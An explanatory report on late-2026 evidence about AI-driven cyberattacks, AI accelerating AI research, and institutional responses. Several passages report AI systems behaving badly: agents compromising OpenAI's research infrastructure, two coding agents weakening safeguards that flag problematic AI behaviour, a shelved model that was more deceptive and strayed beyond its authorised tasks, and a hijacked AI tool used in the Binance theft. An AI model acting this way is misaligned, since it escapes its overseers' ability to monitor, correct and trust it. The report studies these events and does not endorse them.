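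Two days after that release, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on how well the model finds flaws and how well it exploits them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Only one of the benchmarks focuses explicitly on defence, so the result shows how quickly AI is getting better at attacking but not whether defenders are falling behind.

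The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws mattered. Both save time for defenders, who are short of it.

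The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also called the model a step up, with the clearest improvement in simulated attacks that take many steps. However, the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

Later models have reduced that doubt. On 1 December, the NCSC described a sudden, large improvement in AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the institute's hardest hacking test, in which the designers had not planted any flaw. If this ability carries over to real networks, organisations that have fixed every flaw they know about could still be at risk.

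### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

The steady share implies that attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws as before. In 2026, 1.4% comes to at least 1,400 flaws. If the share was the same in 2025, when the total was below 50,000, attackers exploited fewer than 700 that year. These are counts of different flaws rather than attacks, and attackers can use a single flaw against one organisation or thousands.

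Large software makers have responded quickly. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The project that maintains Linux, the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand that month.

Repairs elsewhere have been much slower. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. In a critical review, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% were marked as fixed. The ledger may lag behind actual repairs, and many reports may have been recent, but a maintainer with little time or money cannot work at Microsoft's pace.

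A fix also protects nobody until users install it. The NCSC finds that even hackers linked to foreign states often get in through flaws that already have a patch. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, as The Record reports in *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Updating in a hurry can also cause problems. Widespread patching of flaws found by AI seems to have contributed to a series of American outages in November, according to Johnson's (2026) *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

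Finding flaws is mostly a technical problem, whereas repairing them involves budgets, testing schedules and old equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of gap between capability and adaptation. In most of the economy, slow adaptation delays the benefits of AI, but in cybersecurity it gives attackers more time to exploit flaws.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

For months, attacks did not appear to rise with the number of known flaws. In late September, The Record wrote that nobody had yet observed a comparable increase in attacks, and the NCSC said much the same in its annual review on 3 November. Three weeks later, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Either the review was already out of date or the evidence took about two months to accumulate, so a month without reported attacks is weak evidence of safety.

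Attackers combined automated tools made for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability but made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The security company CrowdStrike described a case in which an attacker's agent, given only rudimentary instructions, found and exploited a weakness at a healthcare organisation in Argentina within 90 minutes.

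Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the reports do not show how many would have happened without it.

The FBI warned on 5 December, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), that attackers using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. It did not say how many attacks had occurred. That week, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

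Demand also rose at companies that help the victims of attacks. Reuters surveyed 16 security firms and found increases in breaches ranging from 30% to a high of 100%, according to *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026). These firms profit from concern about attacks, but some were also turning away paying clients, which they had no obvious reason to invent.

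### What AI contributed to the Binance theft

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered in November, the hackers prepared for months, and their methods included sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

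The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacked AI tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element in the theft. Because the other steps needed no AI, the theft was not, in his view, the AI-powered crime it appeared to be. On this account, the attackers succeeded largely through patience and deception, and Binance's use of AI gave them an extra opening.

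If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence that AI has made attackers more capable. It is better evidence that every agent with access to valuable systems gives intruders something new to hijack. Faster adoption of AI could then help attackers even if they never used it. Nobody has shown whether the thieves would have failed without the tool, so the size of the loss is a poor measure of how much AI contributed.

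### A lasting shift, a transition or better reporting?

The rise in recorded attacks has at least three possible explanations, and each may account for part of it.

AI may have given attackers a lasting advantage, with each new generation of models helping them more than defenders. Chismon's argument gives this view some support, because defenders will always work on live systems, where mistakes can do serious damage. But he describes automated defence as immature rather than impossible. The British government has already extended a four-week trial in which AI searched its networks and found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical.

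Another possibility is a difficult transition, in which attackers benefit until organisations repair the weaknesses that they neglected for decades and that AI has suddenly exposed. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the brush that made it so dangerous. This view fits well with the NCSC's finding that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. But new weaknesses may quickly replace the old ones, because agents are producing so much new code, and unreviewed code tends to have more security flaws.

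Some of the rise may also come from better detection and reporting. The automated tools create a lot of conspicuous network activity, so defenders can spot them easily, and official warnings encourage victims to look for signs of AI. Headline figures can also change sharply when the number of incidents barely does. In the year to August 2025, the NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks, up from 89, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*, but the total number of incidents was almost the same as the year before. Still, better reporting could hardly produce an eightfold rise in Japan within months, or leave security firms too busy to take new clients.

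Attacks have therefore probably increased, and AI is probably a major cause. It is much harder to tell whether this is a lasting shift or a transition, because a wave of attacks on neglected systems in 2026 would be about equally likely in either case. The shift that Narayanan could not see in April 2025 has now appeared, at least for the moment. But his test was whether the balance keeps moving towards attackers as capabilities increase, and one autumn is too short a period to show that.

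Even a lasting shift toward attackers would not by itself justify slowing AI development. In a discussion of biological weapons with Cotra, Narayanan said that a pause makes sense only if it would keep the dangerous capability from attackers. Many of the attackers in the autumn used open models that anyone can download, and pausing work on new models would not take those away.

Several measurements could distinguish the explanations over the next few years.

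| Measurement | If the shift is lasting | If it is a transition | If it is mostly better reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches in a fixed group of organisations that investigators check regularly | Keep rising | Rise, then fall | Stay level |
| Breaches at organisations that install updates promptly | Rise with each generation of models | Stay low | Stay low |
| Age of the flaws that attackers exploit | Increasingly new | Mostly old at first, then fewer of them | No change |
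| Repeated contests between automated attackers and defenders | Attackers win more often | Defenders recover as their tools mature | No trend |

If the NCSC is right about good practice, organisations that maintain their systems well should remain fairly safe even as models improve, so breaches at these organisations would be especially informative. Neglected repairs could not explain a steady rise in these breaches, and better reporting would be an unlikely explanation if the organisations were already monitoring their systems closely. Insurers could collect this data because they see their clients' security practices and losses. The figures from Japan and from the security firms combine careful and careless organisations, so they don't show whether breaches are rising among the careful ones.

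## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

AI has begun to speed up AI research, but nobody has shown that it can keep the process going without people. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and a Claude model had chosen experiments more efficiently than recruited experts. But when researchers gave agents six days to answer an open-ended question, the agents did all the engineering and still wrote papers that experts firmly rejected.

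### Why so much depends on this

Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect automated AI research to lead rapidly to strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold progress back. But in the joint statement in Asterisk Magazine, Narayanan and Kapoor again concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

The concession matters because the rest of the evidence comes from a period when people did most of the work of improving AI. Surveys of offices and hospitals show how quickly organisations absorb technology that improves at the pace of that period. They would be a poor guide if each model helped to build a better one within weeks.

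In a debate with Narayanan, Cotra distinguished the date when AI has replaced every job from the date when its first explosive consequences appear somewhere. The most cautious professions determine when the last job is replaced. Cotra is more worried about the first explosive consequences, which could begin inside a single AI company. Narayanan predicted that AI would affect the rest of the world gradually, whatever happened inside AI companies.

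The AI Futures Project doubts that a lack of real-world data would hold AI back for long. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and the group asks how efficiently an AI would have to learn before it could extract useful knowledge about society from them. That is a fair question about knowledge people already have and put into words. But nobody yet knows what a new drug or an untried economic policy would do, so an AI couldn't learn that from conversations.

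### Four kinds of progress

In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan criticised the common view that self-improvement would lead almost automatically to AGI and superintelligence. He distinguished four kinds of progress and argued that none implies any of the others.

The first is recursive self-improvement, which he thinks companies can achieve in the laboratory. He thinks humanlike AI, which would match people across a range of mental abilities, is still a long way off, partly because creativity is hard to test. Economically transformative AI is already capable enough, but organisations will need a couple of decades to make full use of it. Superintelligence faces limits that no laboratory can remove. Chaos theory, for example, rules out a precise weather forecast for a year from now, and he thinks a surprising number of tasks have similar limits.

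Narayanan counts AI among the tools that make people more capable, so he thinks the contest that matters is between people who use AI and AI acting alone.

Narayanan points out that "recursive self-improvement" can mean very different things. At one extreme, a language model might suggest many small changes to its design or training data, while software tests each one and keeps those that help. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search" (hyperparameters are settings that engineers adjust when they train a model) and notes that automated systems have long done similar work. At the other extreme, AI would replace the creativity of the entire AI research community, hundreds of thousands of people worldwide.

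This distinction is useful because a company could truthfully announce the modest version without being close to the extreme one. But the four kinds of progress are less independent than Narayanan suggests. An AI that could replace the creativity of every AI researcher would already have much of what he thinks humanlike AI lacks. Clinical trials, his preferred example of an external limit, delay new medicines but not the training of the next model, so the limits that matter for self-improvement are those inside AI research.

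### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

In Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI agents can’t yet do open-ended AI research*, the authors' case for slow self-improvement rests on Amdahl's law, the formula that also explains why faster coding has produced few extra software releases. Let *s* be the share of research time that goes to work AI can speed up, and let *k* be how many times faster that work becomes. Then

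overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If AI makes half the work ten times faster, research as a whole becomes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8 times faster. The other half then takes up 91% of the total time, so speeding up the AI-assisted half even more would help little.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
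| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

As *s* approaches 1, the last few percentage points add more to the possible speedup than all the earlier ones. If AI does its part of the work instantly, raising *s* from 50% to 90% raises the maximum speedup from 2 times to 10 times, and raising it from 90% to 99% raises the maximum from 10 times to 100 times. At 100%, only the speed of the AI limits the speedup.

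Self-improvement adds a feedback loop, since faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. Suppose that people working without AI need 12 months to build each generation of models. The AI available at the start gives no speed-up, but each new generation doubles the speed of the work that AI can do. The table shows how long five and ten generations would take.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Five generations | Ten generations |
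|---|---|---|
| None | 60 months | 120 months |
| 50% | 42 months | 72 months |
| 90% | 27 months | 34 months |
| 100% | 23 months | 24 months |

When AI speeds up all the work, the last five generations together take less than a month, which is an intelligence explosion. When it speeds up 90% of the work, progress becomes almost ten times faster and then stops accelerating. The two cases are only four months apart after five generations, so early acceleration is a poor guide to which one is happening. The doubling is an assumption, and if each improvement were harder to find than the last, even full automation might not lead to an explosion.

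Narayanan and Kapoor write that with many bottlenecks left, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts of research suited to AI would make little difference overall. That is true if those parts make up half the work, but if they make up 90%, the same speed-up would compress nine years of research into one. For the thesis to hold, the remaining bottlenecks therefore have to take up a large share of the work.

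Narayanan and Kapoor mention two possible bottlenecks, computing power and data from real-world experiments, and expect others that nobody has noticed because they do not yet slow progress. Companies did not realise how much energy infrastructure they would need, for example, until they began to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. This is a good reason to expect more surprises, but no one can estimate the size of a bottleneck before it is found.

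### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on research inside an AI company. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) came out in September, and a second report with the same main title followed on 18 November.

In September, the company said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Until June, its agents worked fewer total hours than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

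The November report estimates how often agents finish a task without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

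The bottleneck formula gives a rough estimate of how much the doubling could speed up research if research consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks, agents did their share instantly, and nobody had to check the results. Agents that finished 23% of the tasks would make research 1 ÷ 0.77 = 1.3 times as fast, and agents that finished 46% would make it 1 ÷ 0.54 = 1.9 times as fast. The calculation leaves out the time agents save on tasks they can't finish alone, which would raise the estimate, and the work researchers never hand over, which would lower it.

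OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures do not isolate improvements in the models. The agents improved by more than the figures indicate if researchers began handing over harder work, and by less if researchers learned which tasks agents do well and stopped assigning the rest.

OpenAI's way of judging success may also overstate how well the agents perform. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to read the agents' sessions and judge whether they had succeeded, and it excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. This probably removed a lot of open-ended work, where success is hardest to define. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison. In the September data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

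Other figures measure effort rather than progress. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, valued at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. In mid-August, the figures were just over $600 and $7,000. Part of the rise may come from more expensive models. The number of experiments per researcher was also higher in August than in any month since January 2025, but the company had much more computing power by then.

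A researcher can also work much faster without producing much more of value. In a survey of how technical workers use AI, METR (2026) gives the example of an interactive dashboard for a project's data. AI might build it in a fraction of the time previously needed, but the project may hardly need it. Counts of code and experiments include such work.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their coding agents, which comes closer to measuring the agents' value. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, adding agents is like having about 1.7 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.6). But a team that size would not make discoveries 1.7 times as fast if it had to wait for the same computers. OpenAI itself says overall progress will probably not keep pace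 with its measurements, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

Controlling the agents can also slow research down. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra models, and the computing power that researchers gave to those models in the affected work fell by 59% in a week. The restrictions held back the most advanced work, though about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

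### Can AI choose better experiments?

Computing power is the bottleneck that people most often expect to remain, because a faster programmer can't make a training run finish sooner. AI could get around this by choosing experiments more wisely, so that fewer are needed. Researchers call this skill taste, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of it. The test covers designing experiments and interpreting results, but not choosing which problems are worth solving.

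Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested, called the Researcher, could only describe experiments in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it on a single specialised chip and reported the results. A run ended after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours in total. They also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the tasks under the same conditions. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard.

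The main measure is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed for a given score ÷ computing time the model needed for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). A model with that multiplier would take about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert the full 40 hours. Opus 5.5's runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

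Other evidence also suggests that thinking can replace some computing. An earlier model, Opus 5.0, became more efficient the more it reasoned. Models have also become better at predicting how experiments will turn out, and an AI that can predict a result doesn't need to use computing time to obtain it. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that models have closed half the gap between a crude guess and the best possible prediction.

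As an exercise, Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The model's probability of a runaway loop driven by better taste alone rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste improves as quickly in the enormous projects of AI companies as it does in tasks that fit on one chip.

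Their own data give a reason for doubt, because they found no acceleration when they compared only the final scores and ignored computing time. The models' scores relative to the expert's had doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period. In 2026 the models became much quicker at reaching good solutions, but the solutions they ended with improved no faster than before. An intelligence explosion would need both speed and final quality to improve faster, because reaching the same plateau sooner is an advantage only until everyone else reaches it.

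The models also did not invent anything, and neither did the human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found none with an essential part that was new to the literature. It also found none among about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed at least one part. A few days with one chip may be too little for anyone to invent a method, so the test can't confirm Narayanan's view of creativity or show whether people are more inventive than AI.

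### Agents and open-ended research

Narayanan, Kapoor and their collaborators tested something much closer to a whole research project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper and asked it to write its own paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

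Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for computing and full internet access. The agents could not look up the answer because the findings were not yet online. They did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began well, proposing directions close to those the original authors had taken, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and the reviews raised many of the problems the human experts later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, yet both agents stopped with hours left and less than half of their model budget spent.

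They also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. A lack of resources therefore can't explain the failure. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the company's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same problems.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their well-known views on self-improvement could have influenced the study, and they recruited collaborators who disagree with them. Some of these collaborators dispute that the agents lacked creativity. They think the agents became fixed on an early idea and could not use criticism. The disagreement matters for forecasts because developers may find it easier to train a model to start again than to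 be creative.

Other teams have had AI-written papers accepted, including one by the company Sakana's AI Scientist that passed blind review for a 2025 conference workshop. But a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes, and reviewers often disagree. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of them. Asking experts who know the question well is slower but gives a more trustworthy verdict on each paper.

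### How these results fit together

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Claude Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the rejected papers. Its compute multiplier was 0.84, meaning it chose experiments almost as efficiently as the best expert on each task. A model can therefore perform close to expert level when someone else chooses the problem and defines success, but still fail when it has to do both itself.

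In another experiment, they hid the scoring method for four tasks, so the models had to judge their own progress. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both drops were over 50%, but with only four tasks, neither was statistically significant. The human experts had worked with the score visible, so the comparison with them is somewhat unfair to the models.

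The models in TasteVal also did too little to rule out chance results. The best human researchers began by measuring how much their results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. A reliable score can correct the resulting mistakes, but this weakness would be much more harmful in open-ended work. In the shadow evaluations, the agents ran tests that were too small and presented the negative results as real findings.

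OpenAI's figures fit the same pattern. Agents did best at monitoring training runs, where a problem usually shows up in the data. OpenAI's researchers also divide projects into tasks of a few hours, decide which are worth doing and step in when an agent goes wrong. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to make these judgements themselves.

AI has therefore made a large part of AI research much faster, but *s* is still well below 1. Both sides predicted this in their joint statement, so most of these results have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The exception is the three-month doubling time, which fits *AI 2027* better than it fits a gradual rise in automation.

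How much further AI can go without better judgement depends on how much AI progress comes from work that can be clearly scored. Narayanan and Kapoor think such work can make AI systems faster and cheaper but will not lead to explosive progress. They admit they don't know whether open-ended research is a necessary step towards self-improvement. If it isn't, the rejected papers are weak evidence of how soon explosive progress could come.

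### Who makes the decisions inside AI companies?

Narayanan told Cotra which results would change his mind, and the last was broad deference to AI inside AI companies. OpenAI's September report gives a partial look inside one company.

OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. This is weak evidence that people still set the direction, because an agent could choose a project's direction in one paragraph and then write 10,000 lines of code to carry it out.

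On this evidence, OpenAI's researchers depend heavily on agents but do not defer to them, so the result that would change Narayanan's mind has not occurred there. But dependence can turn into deference without anyone deciding that it should. A researcher who supervises many agents has less time to question each suggestion, and may end up approving decisions that the agents have in effect made. OpenAI reports that more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once.

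Agents can also gain influence that nobody gave them. EconoTimes reports that, by OpenAI's own account, two of the company's coding agents weakened safeguards in October that were meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. This was a failure of control, but it shows that agents already work on systems where their choices affect how well people can supervise them.

Companies still haven't published much of what Cotra wanted to see, including any internal experiments in which some staff work with AI and others without it. OpenAI's figures come from usage records and surveys, which can't show what its researchers would have achieved without agents. The September report also leaves out who approves spending and how often managers overrule an agent's recommendation. Companies also choose what to reveal. In July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved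 researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the models' 81-page safety document did not mention this.

METR's November review of Anthropic, which led Kokotajlo's team to bring its forecasts forward, gave outsiders another look inside an AI company. But one review of one company is much less than the continuous view Cotra had in mind.

People on both sides want more disclosure. The joint statement says that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. OpenAI has called for rules requiring companies to report their progress towards self-improvement. On the weekend of the September report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. AI companies have a commercial reason to make their technology sound powerful,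 but that does not easily explain a call to slow down.

### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's longer estimate

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

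The comparison with mathematics holds for the parts of AI research that are as easy to check, such as making a model run more cheaply. But a promising result on one chip may disappear in a training run thousands of times larger. Testing at full scale is too expensive for an AI to learn from millions of failed attempts, as it can with proofs.

In a debate that Patel hosted two weeks later, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. His median estimate for full automation was 2040, which is a decade later than Patel's date but still far from the normal technology thesis. Erdil thinks there is about an even chance that AI will be able to do everything within 14 years, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay ahead in many jobs for at least 50.

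Patel's forecast is easier to check. If AI is going to match the best human researchers by about the end of 2028, agents should soon be able to take the question behind an unpublished paper and write something its authors would accept.

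## Have institutions slowed AI, adapted to it or been bypassed?

By late 2026, hospitals and courts had mostly kept AI out of final decisions, but many doctors and lawyers were using it for the work leading up to them, often without approval or written rules. Governments described AI as unprecedented but mostly dealt with it through ordinary laws, courts and contracts.

### What each side expected

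Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to help keep high-stakes uses of AI slow. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they cited American supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act as examples, and mentioned credible fears of a "runaway bureaucracy". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also lists malpractice liability and professional codes. They expect regulators to respond as new dangers appear. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading.

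Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, expected people to bypass such institutions. His example was Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. After an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. xAI withdrew it briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept using it to check facts.

Alexander also expected AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI early. In *AI 2027*, the US Defense Department signs large contracts with AI companies in late 2026. The department actually signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in mid-2025. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. The contracts therefore don't contradict their thesis, but the thesis also explains little about how armed forces adopt AI.

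### Bans, ballots and a shelved model

In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all students. The districts had little research on AI's effects to guide them. A Stanford review found 1,686 papers on AI and learning, but only 52 could test cause and effect, Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026). Students generally learned more when AI explained things or set practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

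School bans on AI work much better in the classroom than at home. A Common Sense Media survey that OPB reported in October found that nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 have used an AI chatbot or companion. The bans will probably slow the redesign of teaching around AI more than they slow children's use of it.

In November, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which are old complaints about heavy industry and don't depend on how intelligent AI might become.

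The votes could still matter for AI, because they restrict the supply of computing power, not just its use. But a company that loses a vote in one town can try another, and AI construction was still raising American investment in the third quarter. Only restrictions across whole states, or on the power grid, could hold back the largest projects for long.

OpenAI slowed itself down in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

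Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to hold back AI that they can't control, so the decision fits their thesis. But the delay was short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company may also still use a shelved model in its own research, which is where *AI 2027* expects the dangerous acceleration to happen. No regulator forced the decision, and a company under more competitive pressure could decide differently.

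### A trial and a ban

Breast cancer screening in Sweden shows how a careful institution adopts AI. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each scan without AI, and false alarms did not increase. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

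The detection rate, or sensitivity, is

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + cancers diagnosed before the next screening)

Screening with AI missed 12% fewer cancers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without AI, screening found 73.8 of every 100 cancers and missed 26.2. A 12% reduction lowers the number missed to about 23, and at the 80.5% sensitivity reached with AI, that means screening found about 95. If the two groups of women were the same size, radiologists with AI found almost 30% more cancers at screening. Most of the improvement in sensitivity came from these extra cancers, and the figures don't show how many of them would ever have made a woman ill.

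Researchers could count the missed cancers only by waiting for them to appear, and faster computers would not have shortened the wait. When AI improves quickly, a long trial tests a system that is out of date by the time the results come in, so hospitals that insist on such evidence will be using older AI than their staff have on their phones.

Legislators can act faster when a harm is already clear. On 2 December 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. Legislators had added the ban to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in late July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

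The same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The first duties had been due in August 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited this law as an example of what keeps high-stakes AI slow, so the postponement weakens their case. It doesn't show that companies have rushed into high-risk uses, and other laws still apply, including the EU's rules on medical devices. But companies will now have more than a year to build AI into high-risk decisions before the duties begin, and rules are harder to impose on systems that people already depend on.

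### Doctors

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 doctors in January and early February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). It found that 72% used AI for at least one purpose in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% also counts doctors who only know that their practice has AI tools. The survey reports AI use for paperwork and diagnosis separately, so it is more useful than the overall rates the two sides had argued about.

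| Use of AI in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

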